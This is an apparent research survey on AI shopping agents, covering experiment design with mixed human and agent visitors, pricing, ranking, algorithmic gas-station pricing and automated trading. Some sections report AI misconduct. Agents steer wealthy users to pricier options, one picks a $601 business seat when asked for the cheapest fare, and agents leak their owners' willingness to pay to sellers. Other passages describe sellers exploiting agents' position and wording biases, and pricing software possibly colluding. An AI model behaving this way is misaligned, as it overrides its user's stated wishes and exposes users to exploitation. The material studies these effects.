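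The problem is worse when one operator runs hundreds of accounts. If the operator notices a new ranking of product reviews on some accounts, all the accounts may change what they post, including those in the control group. Five hundred accounts with one operator also provide less information than 500 independent participants, so an analyst who treats them as independent will report intervals that are far too narrow. Agents with different owners can cause the same problem if they run on the same model. In the road-choice rooms with 15 agents, all 15 took the same road in 80% of the rounds analyzed.

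### Designs for mixed populations

Experimenters can reduce spillovers between arms by assigning whole groups of participants who affect each other to the same arm. Suppose the shop has separate stock in each of several regions, and each region resembles the example with 60 tents. The shop randomly gives some regions the new page and the others the old one. If 4.5% of people buy in the regions with the new page and 3.0% buy in the regions with the old one, the difference of 1.5 percentage points is the full human total effect.

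The shop can get this result without labels if it has calibrated scores. Among visitors with a given score, the difference between new-page and old-page regions is a weighted average of the total effects on people and on agents. The shop can separate the two effects as it would without spillovers, under the same assumptions about the scores. Unlike Overman and colleagues' equation, this approach allows people and agents to differ in how susceptible they are to spillovers.

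The main drawback of randomizing by region is low precision, because 20 regions provide only 20 units to randomize, however many visitors each one has. Agents also make it harder to keep regions separate, since an agent acting for a customer in one region may connect from a data center in another or compare offers across several. Assigning pages by delivery address would help when an agent connects from another region, but not when it compares offers across regions.

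*Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) defines a randomized saturation design as any design that first assigns clusters (here, regions) at random to treatment proportions, then assigns participants within each cluster to match. Treating whole regions is the special case where the proportions are 0 and 100%. The tent example would give these purchase rates for people.

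| Share of visitors shown the new page | People on the old page | People on the new page |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00% | |
| 25% | 3.16% | 3.79% |
| 50% | 3.33% | 4.00% |
| 75% | 3.53% | 4.24% |
| 100% | | 4.50% |

The middle column shows the spillover. These people all saw the old page, but they bought more often where more of the other visitors saw the new one. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) provides tests for this comparison. An analyst can test whether the spillover is zero for every untreated participant, or whether it stays below a chosen limit. The shop would need labels or scores to apply the comparison to people alone, since agents that saw the old page could be affected differently.

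The intermediate regions are less useful for measuring the total effect because their visitors don't all get the same treatment. *Causal clustering* (2023) shows that this increases bias and recommends treating whole clusters when bias in the overall effect is the main concern. A shop interested in both questions could set most regions to 0% or 100% and a few in between.

If the shop has only one pool of stock, it can switch the page for everyone at random times, such as every few days. This also keeps a person and an agent from being in different arms, as long as both visit in the same period. But effects can outlast a switch, since a tent sold on Monday is no longer in stock on Tuesday. Agents might add to this carryover, because one that checks the shop every hour and waits for favorable terms could move a purchase from one period to another. The shop would then count that purchase as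 a gain for the second page. Leaving out the first part of each period reduces the problem but discards data.

None of these designs shows how the human effect depends on the agent share, which requires also varying who meets whom. *Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments* (Basse, Ding and colleagues, 2019) analyzes studies that randomly assign people to groups, such as students to roommates, to learn how their companions affect them. *Randomization Inference for Composite Experiments with Spillovers and Peer Effects* (2021) considers experiments that randomize both the groups and a treatment, and allows the treatment to spill over within groups.

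In the road-choice game, every mixed room received the tip with the warning, so the experiment shows how people's behavior varied with the number of agents, but not how the warning's effect on people varied. The game could be extended to measure that effect at each of the three agent shares by randomly assigning rooms to receive the tip with or without the warning. With eight rooms per combination, this would take 48 rooms and 480 people. Randomly assigning people who are ready at the same time to different rooms would remove the link between agent share and recruitment order.

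This would be harder on a live platform, because random grouping alone produces little variation in the agent share, and sorting visitors by type score would also change which kinds of people end up together. A discussion site could instead add different numbers of its own disclosed agents to randomly chosen rooms, which would give it reliable labels for those agents. But people may treat a disclosed agent differently from one they take for a person, and agents that strangers send may run on different models.

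## Setting prices and rankings for unlabeled shoppers

A shop sells a camping lantern for $10 and wants to know whether $12 would bring in more money, so it shows each price to a random half of its visitors. At $10, 10% of people and 10% of agents buy the lantern. At $12, 9% of people still buy it but only 2% of agents do, because most agents have found it for less elsewhere. The higher price raises revenue per person from $1.00 to $1.08 and cuts revenue per agent from $1.00 to $0.24.

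| Agent share | Revenue per visitor at $10 | Revenue per visitor at $12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | $1.08 | +8.0% |
| 5% | $1.00 | $1.038 | +3.8% |
| 9.5% | $1.00 | $1.00 | 0 |
| 20% | $1.00 | $0.912 | −8.8% |

The test gives the right answer for the visitors who took part. If 5% of them were agents, the shop would be right to raise its price, but it would lose revenue once the agent share passed 9.5%. The break-even share is so low because the higher price loses the shop 76 cents per agent and gains it only 8 cents per person. That share also depends on whether the shop is trying to maximize revenue or profit. If each lantern costs the shop $4, the higher price increases profit until agents reach 21% of visitors.

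Price tests are also slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3.8 cents per visitor, the shop needs about 110,000 visitors at each price, and the share of visitors who are agents may change during the test.

### What shopping agents respond to

Researchers have measured agents' choices in mock stores, where they can randomize everything on the page. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a page of eight products in two rows of four and asked each model to buy one for an unspecified customer. They ran 500 scenarios in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

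The table shows how one change affects a product that a model would otherwise pick 10% of the time. The price and row figures follow from the study's fitted coefficients, with the other products held fixed.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 20% higher | 7.6% | 7.6% | 6.9% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
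| Top row instead of bottom row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The sponsored figures measure the effect of the label separately from the effect of the position that an advertiser buys. An advertisement that moves a product to the top row could still pay for itself with Claude or GPT-4.1, because the benefit of the better position outweighs the label's penalty.

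GPT-4.1 favored the first column, Claude the two in the middle, and Gemini the third and fourth. Position still mattered when the researchers replaced the page with a plain list of product data, so these preferences don't come only from reading a screenshot. Telling Claude and GPT-4.1 to ignore position made no significant difference.

Other experiments confirm that order matters, but the favored position differs among them. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between two products on separate pages of a test store. When the ratings were equal, 13 of the models showed a significant order effect, and most of those favored the product they viewed second. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) put two product descriptions into a single prompt. GPT-4o picked the first in 56% of trials, although it had clearly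 favored the second in the test store. A seller therefore can't assume that a position that works on one interface will work on another.

Buecheler and colleagues also measured how large a price increase persuasive wording could offset. They added a sentence to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, "Recommended by audio experts" was worth a 19.8% higher price on headphones. "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%, although the model chose the product with that sentence 95% of the time when prices were equal. A shop that only counted how often the model chose the product with each sentence would have badly overrated the scarcity claim. The percentages are rough because they come from six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines.

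Sellers can already exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description, using only its real features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, while a few raised the product's share by more than 20 points. Only one seller rewrote its description in each trial, and the gains would probably shrink if every seller did.

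### Are agents more price-sensitive than people?

The evidence conflicts. Allouah and colleagues estimate price elasticities of −1.6 to −2.2, so a 1% price increase lowers a product's chance of selection by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%. They describe these elasticities as broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers.

Cherep and colleagues tested agents and people on the same 50 product pairs. Being the cheaper product raised the chance of selection by 15 to 34 percentage points for the 13 models with a significant effect, and by 9.4 points for people. When the two products had equal ratings, the effect reached 93 points for Llama 4 Maverick. However, the human figure comes from 30 survey participants and isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, so the true human effect could be much larger or smaller. The agents responded mainly to which product was cheaper and much less to the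 size of the price difference, so they might be more sensitive than people to a 5% difference but not to a 50% one.

Models differ widely even on simple choices. Buecheler and colleagues offered models two identical products, one priced 10% higher. Llama-3.3-70B never chose the more expensive one, while Claude Haiku chose it 18% of the time and Amazon's Nova Micro 44% of the time.

The owner's instructions may matter more than the model. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents that the user was price sensitive, the price coefficients, which had been between −1.6 and −2.0, fell to −5.6 for Claude, −6.6 for Gemini and −9.2 for GPT-4.1. We can apply these coefficients to the lantern if we treat leaving without it as choosing another product. A price of $12 would then lower the agents' purchase rate from 10% to about 7% or 8% with the original instruction, and to between 2% and 4% with the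 price-sensitive one. If 20% of visitors are agents, the higher price raises revenue by 3% to 5% in the first case and lowers it by 4% to 9% in the second.

So the shop can't tell from the agent share alone which price is better. It also needs to know what owners ask their agents for, but it never sees those conversations. The first people to delegate their shopping may be bargain hunters, or they may be busy people with money to spend. None of these three studies randomized prices for real agents and real customers in the same working store, and all of them used models that their makers have since replaced or supplemented. A shop won't know whether agents are more price-sensitive than people on its site until it measures this there.

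### When a model update changes demand

Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release while Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, so the researchers repeated part of their experiment on the same products. The shares of two products, a Fitbit watch and a Kenmore washing machine, each fell by about 25 percentage points, and the best seller changed in some categories. The preview version had been slightly less likely to pick a product if it was in the top row, but the official release was more likely to.

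A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. The official version's preference for the top row grew between August and September 2025. According to the fitted coefficients, moving a product up from the bottom row would have raised a 10% chance of selection to 13.5% in August and 17.7% in September. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed in that time.

Human customers change their habits at different times and for different reasons, so total demand usually moves gradually. Agents that run on the same model all change on the day their maker switches versions. Afterwards, the shop's traffic looks the same and includes as many agents as before, but those agents buy different things.

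The result of a price test run before the update may then be wrong even if the agent share hasn't changed. Suppose 20% of visitors are agents and an update makes them respond to price as Claude Sonnet 4 did with its original instruction. The increase to $12, which used to lose 8.8%, would now gain almost 5%.

The shop can protect itself by keeping a small test running. If it charges $10 and keeps 5% of visitors at $12, the test costs at most 0.44% of revenue at a 20% agent share. With 10,000 visitors a day, it would take about a month to clearly detect a difference of 9 cents per visitor. That is too slow to catch an update on the day it happens, but much better than relying on last year's result.

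### What agents reveal about their owners

An agent's choices also reveal information about the person who sent it. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles and emails of invented users, then had every user make the same requests. Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The price gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for a flight between Denver and Chicago and $284 a month for health insurance.

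Averaged across models, the flights suggested to wealthy users cost $85 more than those suggested without any personal information, and the flights suggested to poorer users cost $51 less. Some of these differences may match what the users would have wanted, but when one user asked for the most affordable fare, the agent found three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class seat over a $91 economy one. Withholding financial information removed most of the gap on flights. Withholding employment information widened GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%, because the model relied more on the financial details it still had.

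Agents' price sensitivity therefore depends partly on whose agents they are. Wealthy customers' agents may hardly react to a price that drives away other customers' agents.

A seller can learn more by talking to a shopper's agent. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) describes an experiment in which a buyer agent discussed headphones with a seller's agent for up to four turns. The buyer agent had either a confidential budget or a description of its owner (a consultant who travels often, for example) that included no dollar figure. The researchers wrote the descriptions to suggest six levels of willingness to pay, from $50 to $500. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the owner would pay.

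When the agent had only the description, the estimates rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar of intended willingness to pay, compared with just 21 cents with a confidential budget. Deleting every reference to the owner's job, lifestyle or possessions from the conversations only reduced the $1.00 increase to 93 cents, because the agents still revealed their owners' willingness to pay through what they asked about and which price gaps they hesitated over.

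A slope of 1.00 means the estimates were right on average across the range, but the typical error was $48. A seller that charged exactly the estimated maximum would lose every customer whose limit it had overestimated. The descriptions were also invented to fit a price level, so the experiment shows that agents convey what a description implies, but not how well real people's descriptions predict what they would pay.

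Telling the agent not to disclose information won't fix this, because the agent needs the description to shop well. Alavi and Nozari suggest routing requests through an intermediary that removes identities, rotating between profiles, or pooling many buyers' requests. Each would make the agent's choices less personalized.

### Prices when agents compare every product

A single shop's test holds its rivals' prices fixed, but if agents become common, rivals will change their prices too. Economic theory from 2026 is mixed on whether prices would fall, even though an agent can compare every offer with almost no effort.

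Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, distinguish between agents making it easier to check a product and agents finding out more about it before purchase. When similar sellers set their own prices, easier checking leaves consumers at least as well off, but finding out more can hurt them by weakening competition. For example, if two tents both look suitable to a camper, their sellers have to compete on price. If an agent discovers that only one of them fits in the camper's car, that tent's seller no longer has to compete with the other.

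Prices also depend on which products a store stocks. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models three products of high, middle and low quality, of which a platform carries two. Without AI, people compare only those two and give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out. An AI assistant sees all three products and shows each person the best two, while an AI agent picks one itself.

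If the platform carries the high- and low-quality products, the assistant lowers both prices, because the middle product now competes with them. If it carries the high- and middle-quality products, their prices can rise. The maker of the middle product has to charge everyone the same price, so a price cut to win budget shoppers from the low-quality product would also go to customers who were choosing between the middle- and high-quality ones. The maker may decide that the cut isn't worth it. An agent can also raise these prices by giving quality its full weight where people had undervalued it. The model assumes that the AI knows exactly what each person wants, but real agents don't.

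A more accurate AI buyer also doesn't necessarily help its owner. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) simulated two sellers of subscriptions with complicated fees. An AI buyer with a calculator chose the best offer 84% of the time, while one that received verified total prices did so 69% of the time. But sellers choose their prices and fee descriptions with the buyer's mistakes in mind, and a few mistakes on high-margin offers can earn them more than many mistakes on cheap ones. Once Ning accounted for this, the worst outcome for consumers was 32.9 units of surplus with the calculator and 53.1 with verified totals. This ranking is fragile, because the difference ranged from −13 to +34 units when recalculated on resampled scenarios.

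The closest match to the shop's situation is a simulated car-rental market in which sellers can't see who has an assistant. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave half of the renters AI assistants that could cancel an optional extra included in the contract by default. When sellers' behavior was held fixed, renters with assistants spent $13.70 less per day. When sellers could respond, they raised the daily rate by about $4.40 and cut their fees, and the saving shrank to $8.70.

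In theory, this should have raised costs for renters without assistants, because they faced the higher rate and still owed the fees. Huang and Xiao forecast an extra $3.60 a day, but the simulation gave $0.38 (interval about −$0.60 to +$1.30) because sellers dropped some fees for everyone. However, language models also played the renters, and they read the small print on 82.5% of days, compared with 1% or less in studies of real shoppers. Sellers may have less reason to give up hidden fees when customers don't read the small print, so the result is weak evidence that people without agents would not pay more.

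### Learning from customers who may mislead

Many shops use an algorithm to choose what to show customers and adjust the selection as purchases come in. Some of these algorithms are designed to withstand a fraction of misleading customers, so they seem well suited to shops that cannot tell which customers are AI agents.

Chen, Krishnamurthy and Wang (2019), in *Robust Dynamic Assortment Optimization in the Presence of Outlier Customers*, consider a seller with N products who can show at most K of them to each of T customers. Typical customers follow a standard choice model in which each product has an unknown appeal, v:

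chance of buying product i = v_i / (1 + sum of v over the products shown)

If a lantern has an appeal of 0.4 and a tent 0.6, a customer who sees both buys the lantern 20% of the time, the tent 30% of the time and nothing 50% of the time. Up to a fraction ε of the customers are outliers, who can buy anything, arrive at any time and react to what the algorithm has done so far.

Standard learning algorithms do badly here because they narrow their error margins as if every customer were typical. If a few early outliers ignore the lantern, the algorithm estimates that nobody wants it and stops showing it. It then collects no data on the lantern from later, typical customers that could correct the estimate.

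The method of Chen and colleagues avoids this by dropping products slowly. It works in rounds, each twice as long as the one before:

1. For each customer, it picks one of the remaining products at random and shows the best assortment that includes it, according to the current estimates.
2. It counts how often customers buy the picked product and how often they buy nothing. The ratio of the two estimates the product's appeal. For the lantern it is 20% to 50%, or 0.4, whatever else is on the page.
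3. At the end of the round, it calculates an error margin wide enough to cover the damage if all the outliers had arrived in that round.
4. It drops a product only if the best assortment containing it earns less than the best assortment overall by more than twice that margin.

With high probability, the method never drops a product that belongs in the best assortment. The random choice in step 1 means customers keep seeing every remaining product, so later data can correct earlier errors.

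Regret is the revenue the seller loses while learning, compared with showing typical customers the best assortment from the start. If ε is small, the regret is at most about

ε × K² × T + √(K × N × T)

leaving out constants and logarithms. The square root is the ordinary cost of learning. With 100 times as many customers it grows only tenfold, so the loss per customer shrinks toward zero. The other term grows in step with T, so the loss per customer from outliers never goes away. No algorithm can avoid this entirely, because Chen and colleagues prove that some loss proportional to ε × T + √(N × T) is inevitable in the worst case. With 100 products and a million customers, outliers become the larger part of that minimum once they exceed about 1% of customers.

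The guarantee weakens quickly as the outlier share rises. The model scales revenue so that no sale is worth more than 1. If the seller shows four products at a time and 5% of customers are outliers, ε × K² is already 0.8 per customer, so the bound is almost uninformative. The method may still do well in practice, since the bound covers worst-case outliers.

A seller who doesn't know the outlier share ε can run several copies of the method, each with a different assumed value. The algorithm sends most customers to the copies that assume few outliers, which learn fastest. If data from a copy with a higher assumed share suggest that an assortment used by those copies is much too poor, the algorithm drops the lowest assumed share and starts again.

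In *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*, Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues (2021) study the related problem of ranking products when some users are fake. Most customers look at only the first few products in a list, so a seller can gain by paying a click farm to push its product up the ranking. Standard ranking algorithms may then settle permanently on a poor order. Their method compares products in pairs and ranks one above another only when the evidence is stronger than fake users could have produced. They prove that it reaches the best ranking for real customers and extend it to platforms that don't know how many users are fake.

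Ignoring fake users makes sense because they never intended to buy anything, but shopping agents do pay. Both methods optimize for typical or real customers and treat purchases by anyone else only as a source of error. Suppose the lantern shop set its prices the same way, treating agents as the outliers. Even if the method worked perfectly, the shop would find that people bring in more revenue at $12 and charge everyone that price. If 20% of its shoppers were agents, it would lose 8.8% of its revenue.

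These methods suit a shop that wants to know what people prefer, or one whose unusual visitors click but don't buy. If a shop's goal is revenue, it should count agents' purchases too.

Ranking products is also difficult because agents' purchases depend partly on where each product appeared on the page. A shop that promotes its best sellers might promote a product because it was in the column GPT-4.1 chooses from most often. Shuffling positions for a small random share of visits would let the shop separate a product's appeal from the effect of its position.

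Agents' rejections can also mislead a ranking. In the model of Lucier and colleagues, more thorough checking before purchase can leave the market less informed if the platform sees only that a product failed, but not why. The platform records the same failure whether an agent rejects a tent because it leaks or because it won't fit in the owner's car. It may then give a low rank to a good tent that suits most other campers.

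### One price, two prices or a separate channel

The shop could charge everyone the same price, set prices by type score, or sell to agents through a separate channel. The table compares these options for the lantern when 20% of shoppers are agents, assuming nobody changes how they shop in response. The flags come from the detector in the earlier example, which catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of people.

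| Policy | Revenue per visitor |
|---|---|
| $12 for everyone | $0.912 |
| $10 for everyone | $1.00 |
| $10 for flagged visitors, $12 for the rest | $1.046 |
| $10 for all agents, $12 for all people | $1.064 |

Charging everyone the same price is the simplest policy, and it gives nobody a reason to disguise themselves. Its drawback is that people and agents affect each other's price. At a 20% agent share, people who would have paid $12 get the lantern for $10 because so many visitors are agents. If the agent share fell below 9.5%, the better single price would be $12, and most agents would leave. The shop needs a current estimate of the agent share but doesn't need to identify which visitors are agents.

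Setting prices by type score would bring in up to 6.4% more. A visitor with score Q is worth 1.08 × Q + 0.24 × (1 − Q) dollars at the higher price, which is more than $1.00 only if Q is above the break-even share of 0.905. The shop would therefore offer $10 to anyone with at least a 9.5% chance of being an agent. Some of those visitors would be people, who would benefit from getting the lower price by mistake.

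The gain would probably not last. A person who learns that agents pay $10 can send an agent to buy the lantern, or just to check the price. If everyone did so, revenue would return to $1.00 and the shop would have paid for a detector without benefit. If agents were instead the less price-sensitive group and the shop charged them more, their makers would have a reason to make them look human. In either case, visitors start to imitate the group that pays less, and the scores lose their calibration. If the shop also uses those scores to estimate the human effect in its experiments, its pricing would make those estimates less accurate.

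The shop could get agents to identify themselves by offering them a separate channel, with a data feed and direct checkout at $10, while the website charges $12. Agents using the channel could also report why they rejected a product, which would help with rankings. People can still send an agent through it, so the shop has to weigh the agents it gains against the people who switch. With 5% agents, the best single price is $12, which brings in $1.038 per visitor. A channel that attracted every agent would raise this to $1.076, and the shop would still earn more than with a single price as long as fewer than half of its human customers switched.

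The shop can't charge more in the channel than on its website, because agents would compare the two and use the cheaper one. Even equal prices may not keep them there, since in Forter's figures agents moved from commerce protocols to stores' ordinary pages during autumn 2026. The shop might have to offer something else, such as reserved stock or easier returns. If the channel involves conversation, owners may also worry about how much their agents reveal. A promise not to use those conversations to set prices could matter more to them than a small discount.

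## Automated bidders, traders and price-setters

Gas stations, stock traders and advertisers used software to set prices, trade and bid long before AI agents began to shop, but public records seldom showed who used it. Economists studying how this software affected prices first had to find signs of it in the prices, orders and bids. Most of their studies therefore cover automated participants in general, not AI agents specifically.

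### Gas stations that suddenly reprice

Since August 2013, German gas stations have had to report every price change to a federal office in real time. The records don't show whether a manager or a program chose the price. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used them in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study AI-based pricing software, which became widely available in Germany in 2017. Two of the four researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarize the work in an article with the same title.

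The researchers looked for structural breaks, which are dates when a station's behavior changed and stayed changed. Suppose a station changed its price four times a day until June 2017 and nine times a day afterwards. For each week in the station's history, the test calculates an F-statistic, which is large if separate averages before and after that week fit the data much better than a single average. The week with the highest F-statistic is the best candidate for the break.

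A station might change one pricing habit for many reasons, such as a new manager, so the researchers tracked four: the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to rivals, and how strongly prices responded to crude oil and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the best-candidate weeks for a change in at least two of these habits fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test.

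That count is weak evidence by itself, because every history has a week with the highest F-statistic, even if nothing happened. If the four best weeks were scattered at random over three years, at least two of them would fall within four weeks of each other at about 27% of stations. Requiring each break to be large would remove many such coincidences. The timing of the breaks is stronger evidence, because most came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were bringing the software to market, whereas chance breaks would be spread over the whole period.

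The result also depends on the choice of markers. In a draft of the same study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three markers, including the average size of price changes, and counted about 30% of stations as adopters. They estimated a 9% effect on margins, compared with about 15% in the later version.

### What the software did to margins

A gas station's margin is its retail price minus the wholesale price. Comparing adopters' margins with those of other stations would be misleading, because stations choose whether to adopt. One station might buy the software because a new rival is reducing its profits, and another because it has a skilled manager who would have raised margins anyway.

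Assad and colleagues used the station's brand as an instrument. A brand's headquarters can subsidize new technology or train its stations to use it, as some did with electronic payment, and it has little reason to base that decision on one station's manager or rivals. The researchers couldn't observe headquarters' decisions, so they used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted. Suppose 50% of one brand's stations adopt and 10% of another's do, and margins rise by 0.4 cents per liter more at the first brand. Dividing 0.4 cents by the difference in adoption rates, 0.4, gives an effect of 1 cent per liter at stations that adopt because of their brand.

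This works only if the brands that promoted the software didn't do anything else at the same time that raised margins. Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in 2015, and if a brand had introduced a similar one in 2017, its effect would have been hard to separate from the software's. As a check, the 2021 draft used local broadband quality as an alternative instrument, since most of the software runs in the cloud. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger.

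Misidentifying adopters inflates the estimate, as misreported delegation did in the free-trial example. If the breaks identify 80% of true adopters and wrongly flag 5% of other stations, the measured gap in adoption between brands is 75% of the real one, so a true increase of 11% would appear as about 15%.

The increase, about 15% on average, also varied widely between markets. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Better demand forecasts can't easily explain this pattern, because they should also help a station with no rivals. After all the stations in a market had adopted, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Stations have little to gain from cutting prices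 if they expect rivals to match the cuts at once.

### Did the software learn to keep prices high?

In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. Assad and colleagues took the delay as a sign that the algorithms were learning not to undercut each other, as others had done in simulations by Calvano and colleagues.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that the simulated algorithms in this comparison needed about a million steps to settle on high prices, while German stations changed prices about once an hour. At that rate, a million steps would take about 114 years. The paper uses soft actor-critic, a newer family of learning algorithms, to see whether collusion could develop on a realistic timescale. Real vendors also train their software on past prices and sales before a station uses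 it, which gives it a head start, but those records can't show how a rival's new software will react.

A simpler explanation is that stations bought the same software. A vendor that serves two neighboring stations could coordinate their prices without either program learning anything about the other. The price data don't show which vendor a station used, so Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census. A court case might also produce this information. ccentral.ca's *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026) reports on a proposed class action, filed in June 2026, that accuses Marathon, Circle K and others of coordinating prices through software from Kalibrate. The claims are unproven, but a list of Kalibrate's customers would label stations far more reliably than breaks in their prices do.

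People may also interfere with the software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which algorithms kept prices high when they competed with each other. When participants could choose whether to adopt an algorithm, there was little evidence of higher prices. Participants repeatedly overrode the algorithms and undercut rival algorithms' prices, which discouraged others from adopting. This is compatible with the German result, since vendors say most customers let the software run by itself, but it limits how far we can generalize from that result. If managers often step in, a station also has no fixed type, so a single adoption date misdescribes it.

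*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) infers which online sellers use algorithms from how closely their prices move together. It finds that more use of algorithms goes with lower prices where products take shoppers a lot of time or effort to find. Correlated prices are weaker evidence of algorithm use than a sudden break in pricing, because two human sellers who buy from the same wholesaler may also change their prices together.

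### Message traffic as a measure of automated trading

Stock exchanges match offers to buy with offers to sell. Suppose the best standing offer to buy a share is $9.99 and the best standing offer to sell is $10.01. The 2-cent gap is the bid-ask spread. Someone who buys immediately pays 1 cent, or 10 basis points (hundredths of a percent), more than the $10.00 midpoint. The standing offers are called limit orders, and an order that accepts one is a market order. A market maker posts offers on both sides and hopes to earn the spread.

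By the mid-2000s, algorithms handled a growing share of this trading and spreads had narrowed. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity*, asked whether the algorithms had caused the narrowing. The New York Stock Exchange's data didn't show whether a program had generated an order, so the researchers used the number of electronic messages as a proxy, because programs submit and cancel orders electronically and much faster than people do.

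Trading had also grown, which would have produced more messages even if nobody had switched to algorithms. In a 2007 draft, Hendershott and colleagues therefore divided trading volume by the number of messages. In the largest stocks, messages rose from about 35 per minute in 2001 to about 250 at the end of 2005, while volume per message fell from about $7,000 to about $1,100.

This proxy measures how intensely algorithms trade, not how many traders use them. If existing programs start to break large orders into smaller pieces, the number of messages increases even though no program has replaced a person. Hendershott and colleagues wanted to capture such changes, but an analyst couldn't use the proxy to calculate the human share of traders.

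A correlation between messages and narrow spreads wouldn't settle the question either, because algorithms may prefer stocks that are already cheap to trade. The researchers therefore used a change in the exchange's procedures as an instrument. Specialists had been entering the best prices by hand. Between January 29 and May 27, 2003, the exchange switched its stocks in stages to "autoquote", which published new prices automatically. This gave algorithms faster feedback, and message traffic rose. On any day of the transition, the researchers could compare stocks that had switched with stocks that hadn't, so news that moved the whole market didn't distort the result.

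In conference slides on the study, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008) estimate that, for the largest fifth of stocks, each $100 fall in volume per message reduced the cost of an immediate trade, measured from the midpoint, by 0.18 basis points. Market makers lost 0.53 basis points less to better-informed traders but kept 0.35 more as revenue. They suggest that revenue rose because the first good algorithms faced little competition from each other. The estimates for smaller stocks were too imprecise to show whether trading became cheaper, partly because autoquote changed message traffic less in those stocks.

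The method assumes that autoquote affected trading costs only through algorithms. That may not be entirely true, since people who traded from a screen also saw more up-to-date prices. More frequent updates could also change the measured spread if old quotes had stayed on the screen after better offers arrived.

### A fee that fell on fast traders

The New York study estimates trading costs for all traders together. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, used data that separated some groups of traders and a Canadian policy that discouraged the most active algorithms.

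Until April 2012, the regulator IIROC covered its costs by charging for completed trades. It then began charging for every message too, including new and canceled orders. This mattered most to market-making programs, which keep revising their offers as news arrives. Malinova and colleagues classed 94 of 3,516 trader accounts as "message-intensive" because they were in the top 5% for both total messages and messages per trade. These accounts sent over 80% of all messages. Their messages fell by about 31% from March to April.

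Most small investors saw no direct change, because their brokers charged them only ordinary commissions. If their trading costs changed anyway, the cause must have been the behavior of other traders. A policy that directly changes the behavior of only automated participants can therefore be used to estimate their effect on people. This effect is a spillover, unlike the human effect in the earlier page tests, because the treatment reaches people only through the agents around them.

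Bid-ask spreads rose by 9% across the market, presumably because market makers who updated their offers less often wanted more compensation for the risk of trading at an outdated price. Institutions that built large positions paid more for immediate trades. Small investors' costs for immediate trades didn't change significantly, but they did 46% of their trading through limit orders, which became less profitable because prices moved against them more often after a trade.

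A later version of the study, from 2018, reached a different conclusion about small investors' immediate trades. It found a significant increase of 0.9 basis points, according to *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2018). Neither version suggests that small investors gained when fast traders pulled back.

Large investors did gain in some cases. Korajczyk and Murphy studied about 1.2 million institutional trades around the same fee and separated two costs. The fixed cost, which reflects the spread, rose by about three basis points. The price impact, which is how far a large order pushes the price against the investor, fell by about 15%. Trades below roughly $2 million became more expensive and larger ones cheaper. Price impact fell by 28% for the investors whose past trades had been most profitable. Fast traders seem to detect large orders in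 progress and compete with them, so an average over all institutions would not show who benefits.

### When a policy moves more than the machines

The Canadian fee singled out message-intensive traders less precisely than it first appears. Malinova and colleagues put the new charge at about $0.00022 per message and estimate that the charge per trade rose from $0.022 to $0.055. A typical message-intensive account, which sent 250,000 messages and made 5,000 trades a day, would have paid about $55 a day for messages and an extra $165 for trades. Most of the increase therefore came from the per-trade charge, which also applied to other traders' orders, even if many of those traders never saw it.

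It's also surprising that $55 a day would change the behavior of a firm that trades on this scale. Malinova and colleagues suggest that traders reacted to uncertainty, because nobody knew the fee until the regulator added up April's messages. If so, the response could have faded once the bills arrived. Their two-month sample can't show whether it did, although they note that another study found wider spreads on a smaller Canadian exchange over 19 months.

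The fee also took effect for all stocks on the same day. Malinova and colleagues adjust for a measure of US market volatility, but any other change in April that affected Canadian trading costs would still distort the comparison. New York's staged switch is less vulnerable to this problem, because an unrelated event would have had to follow the exchange's schedule to distort the results.

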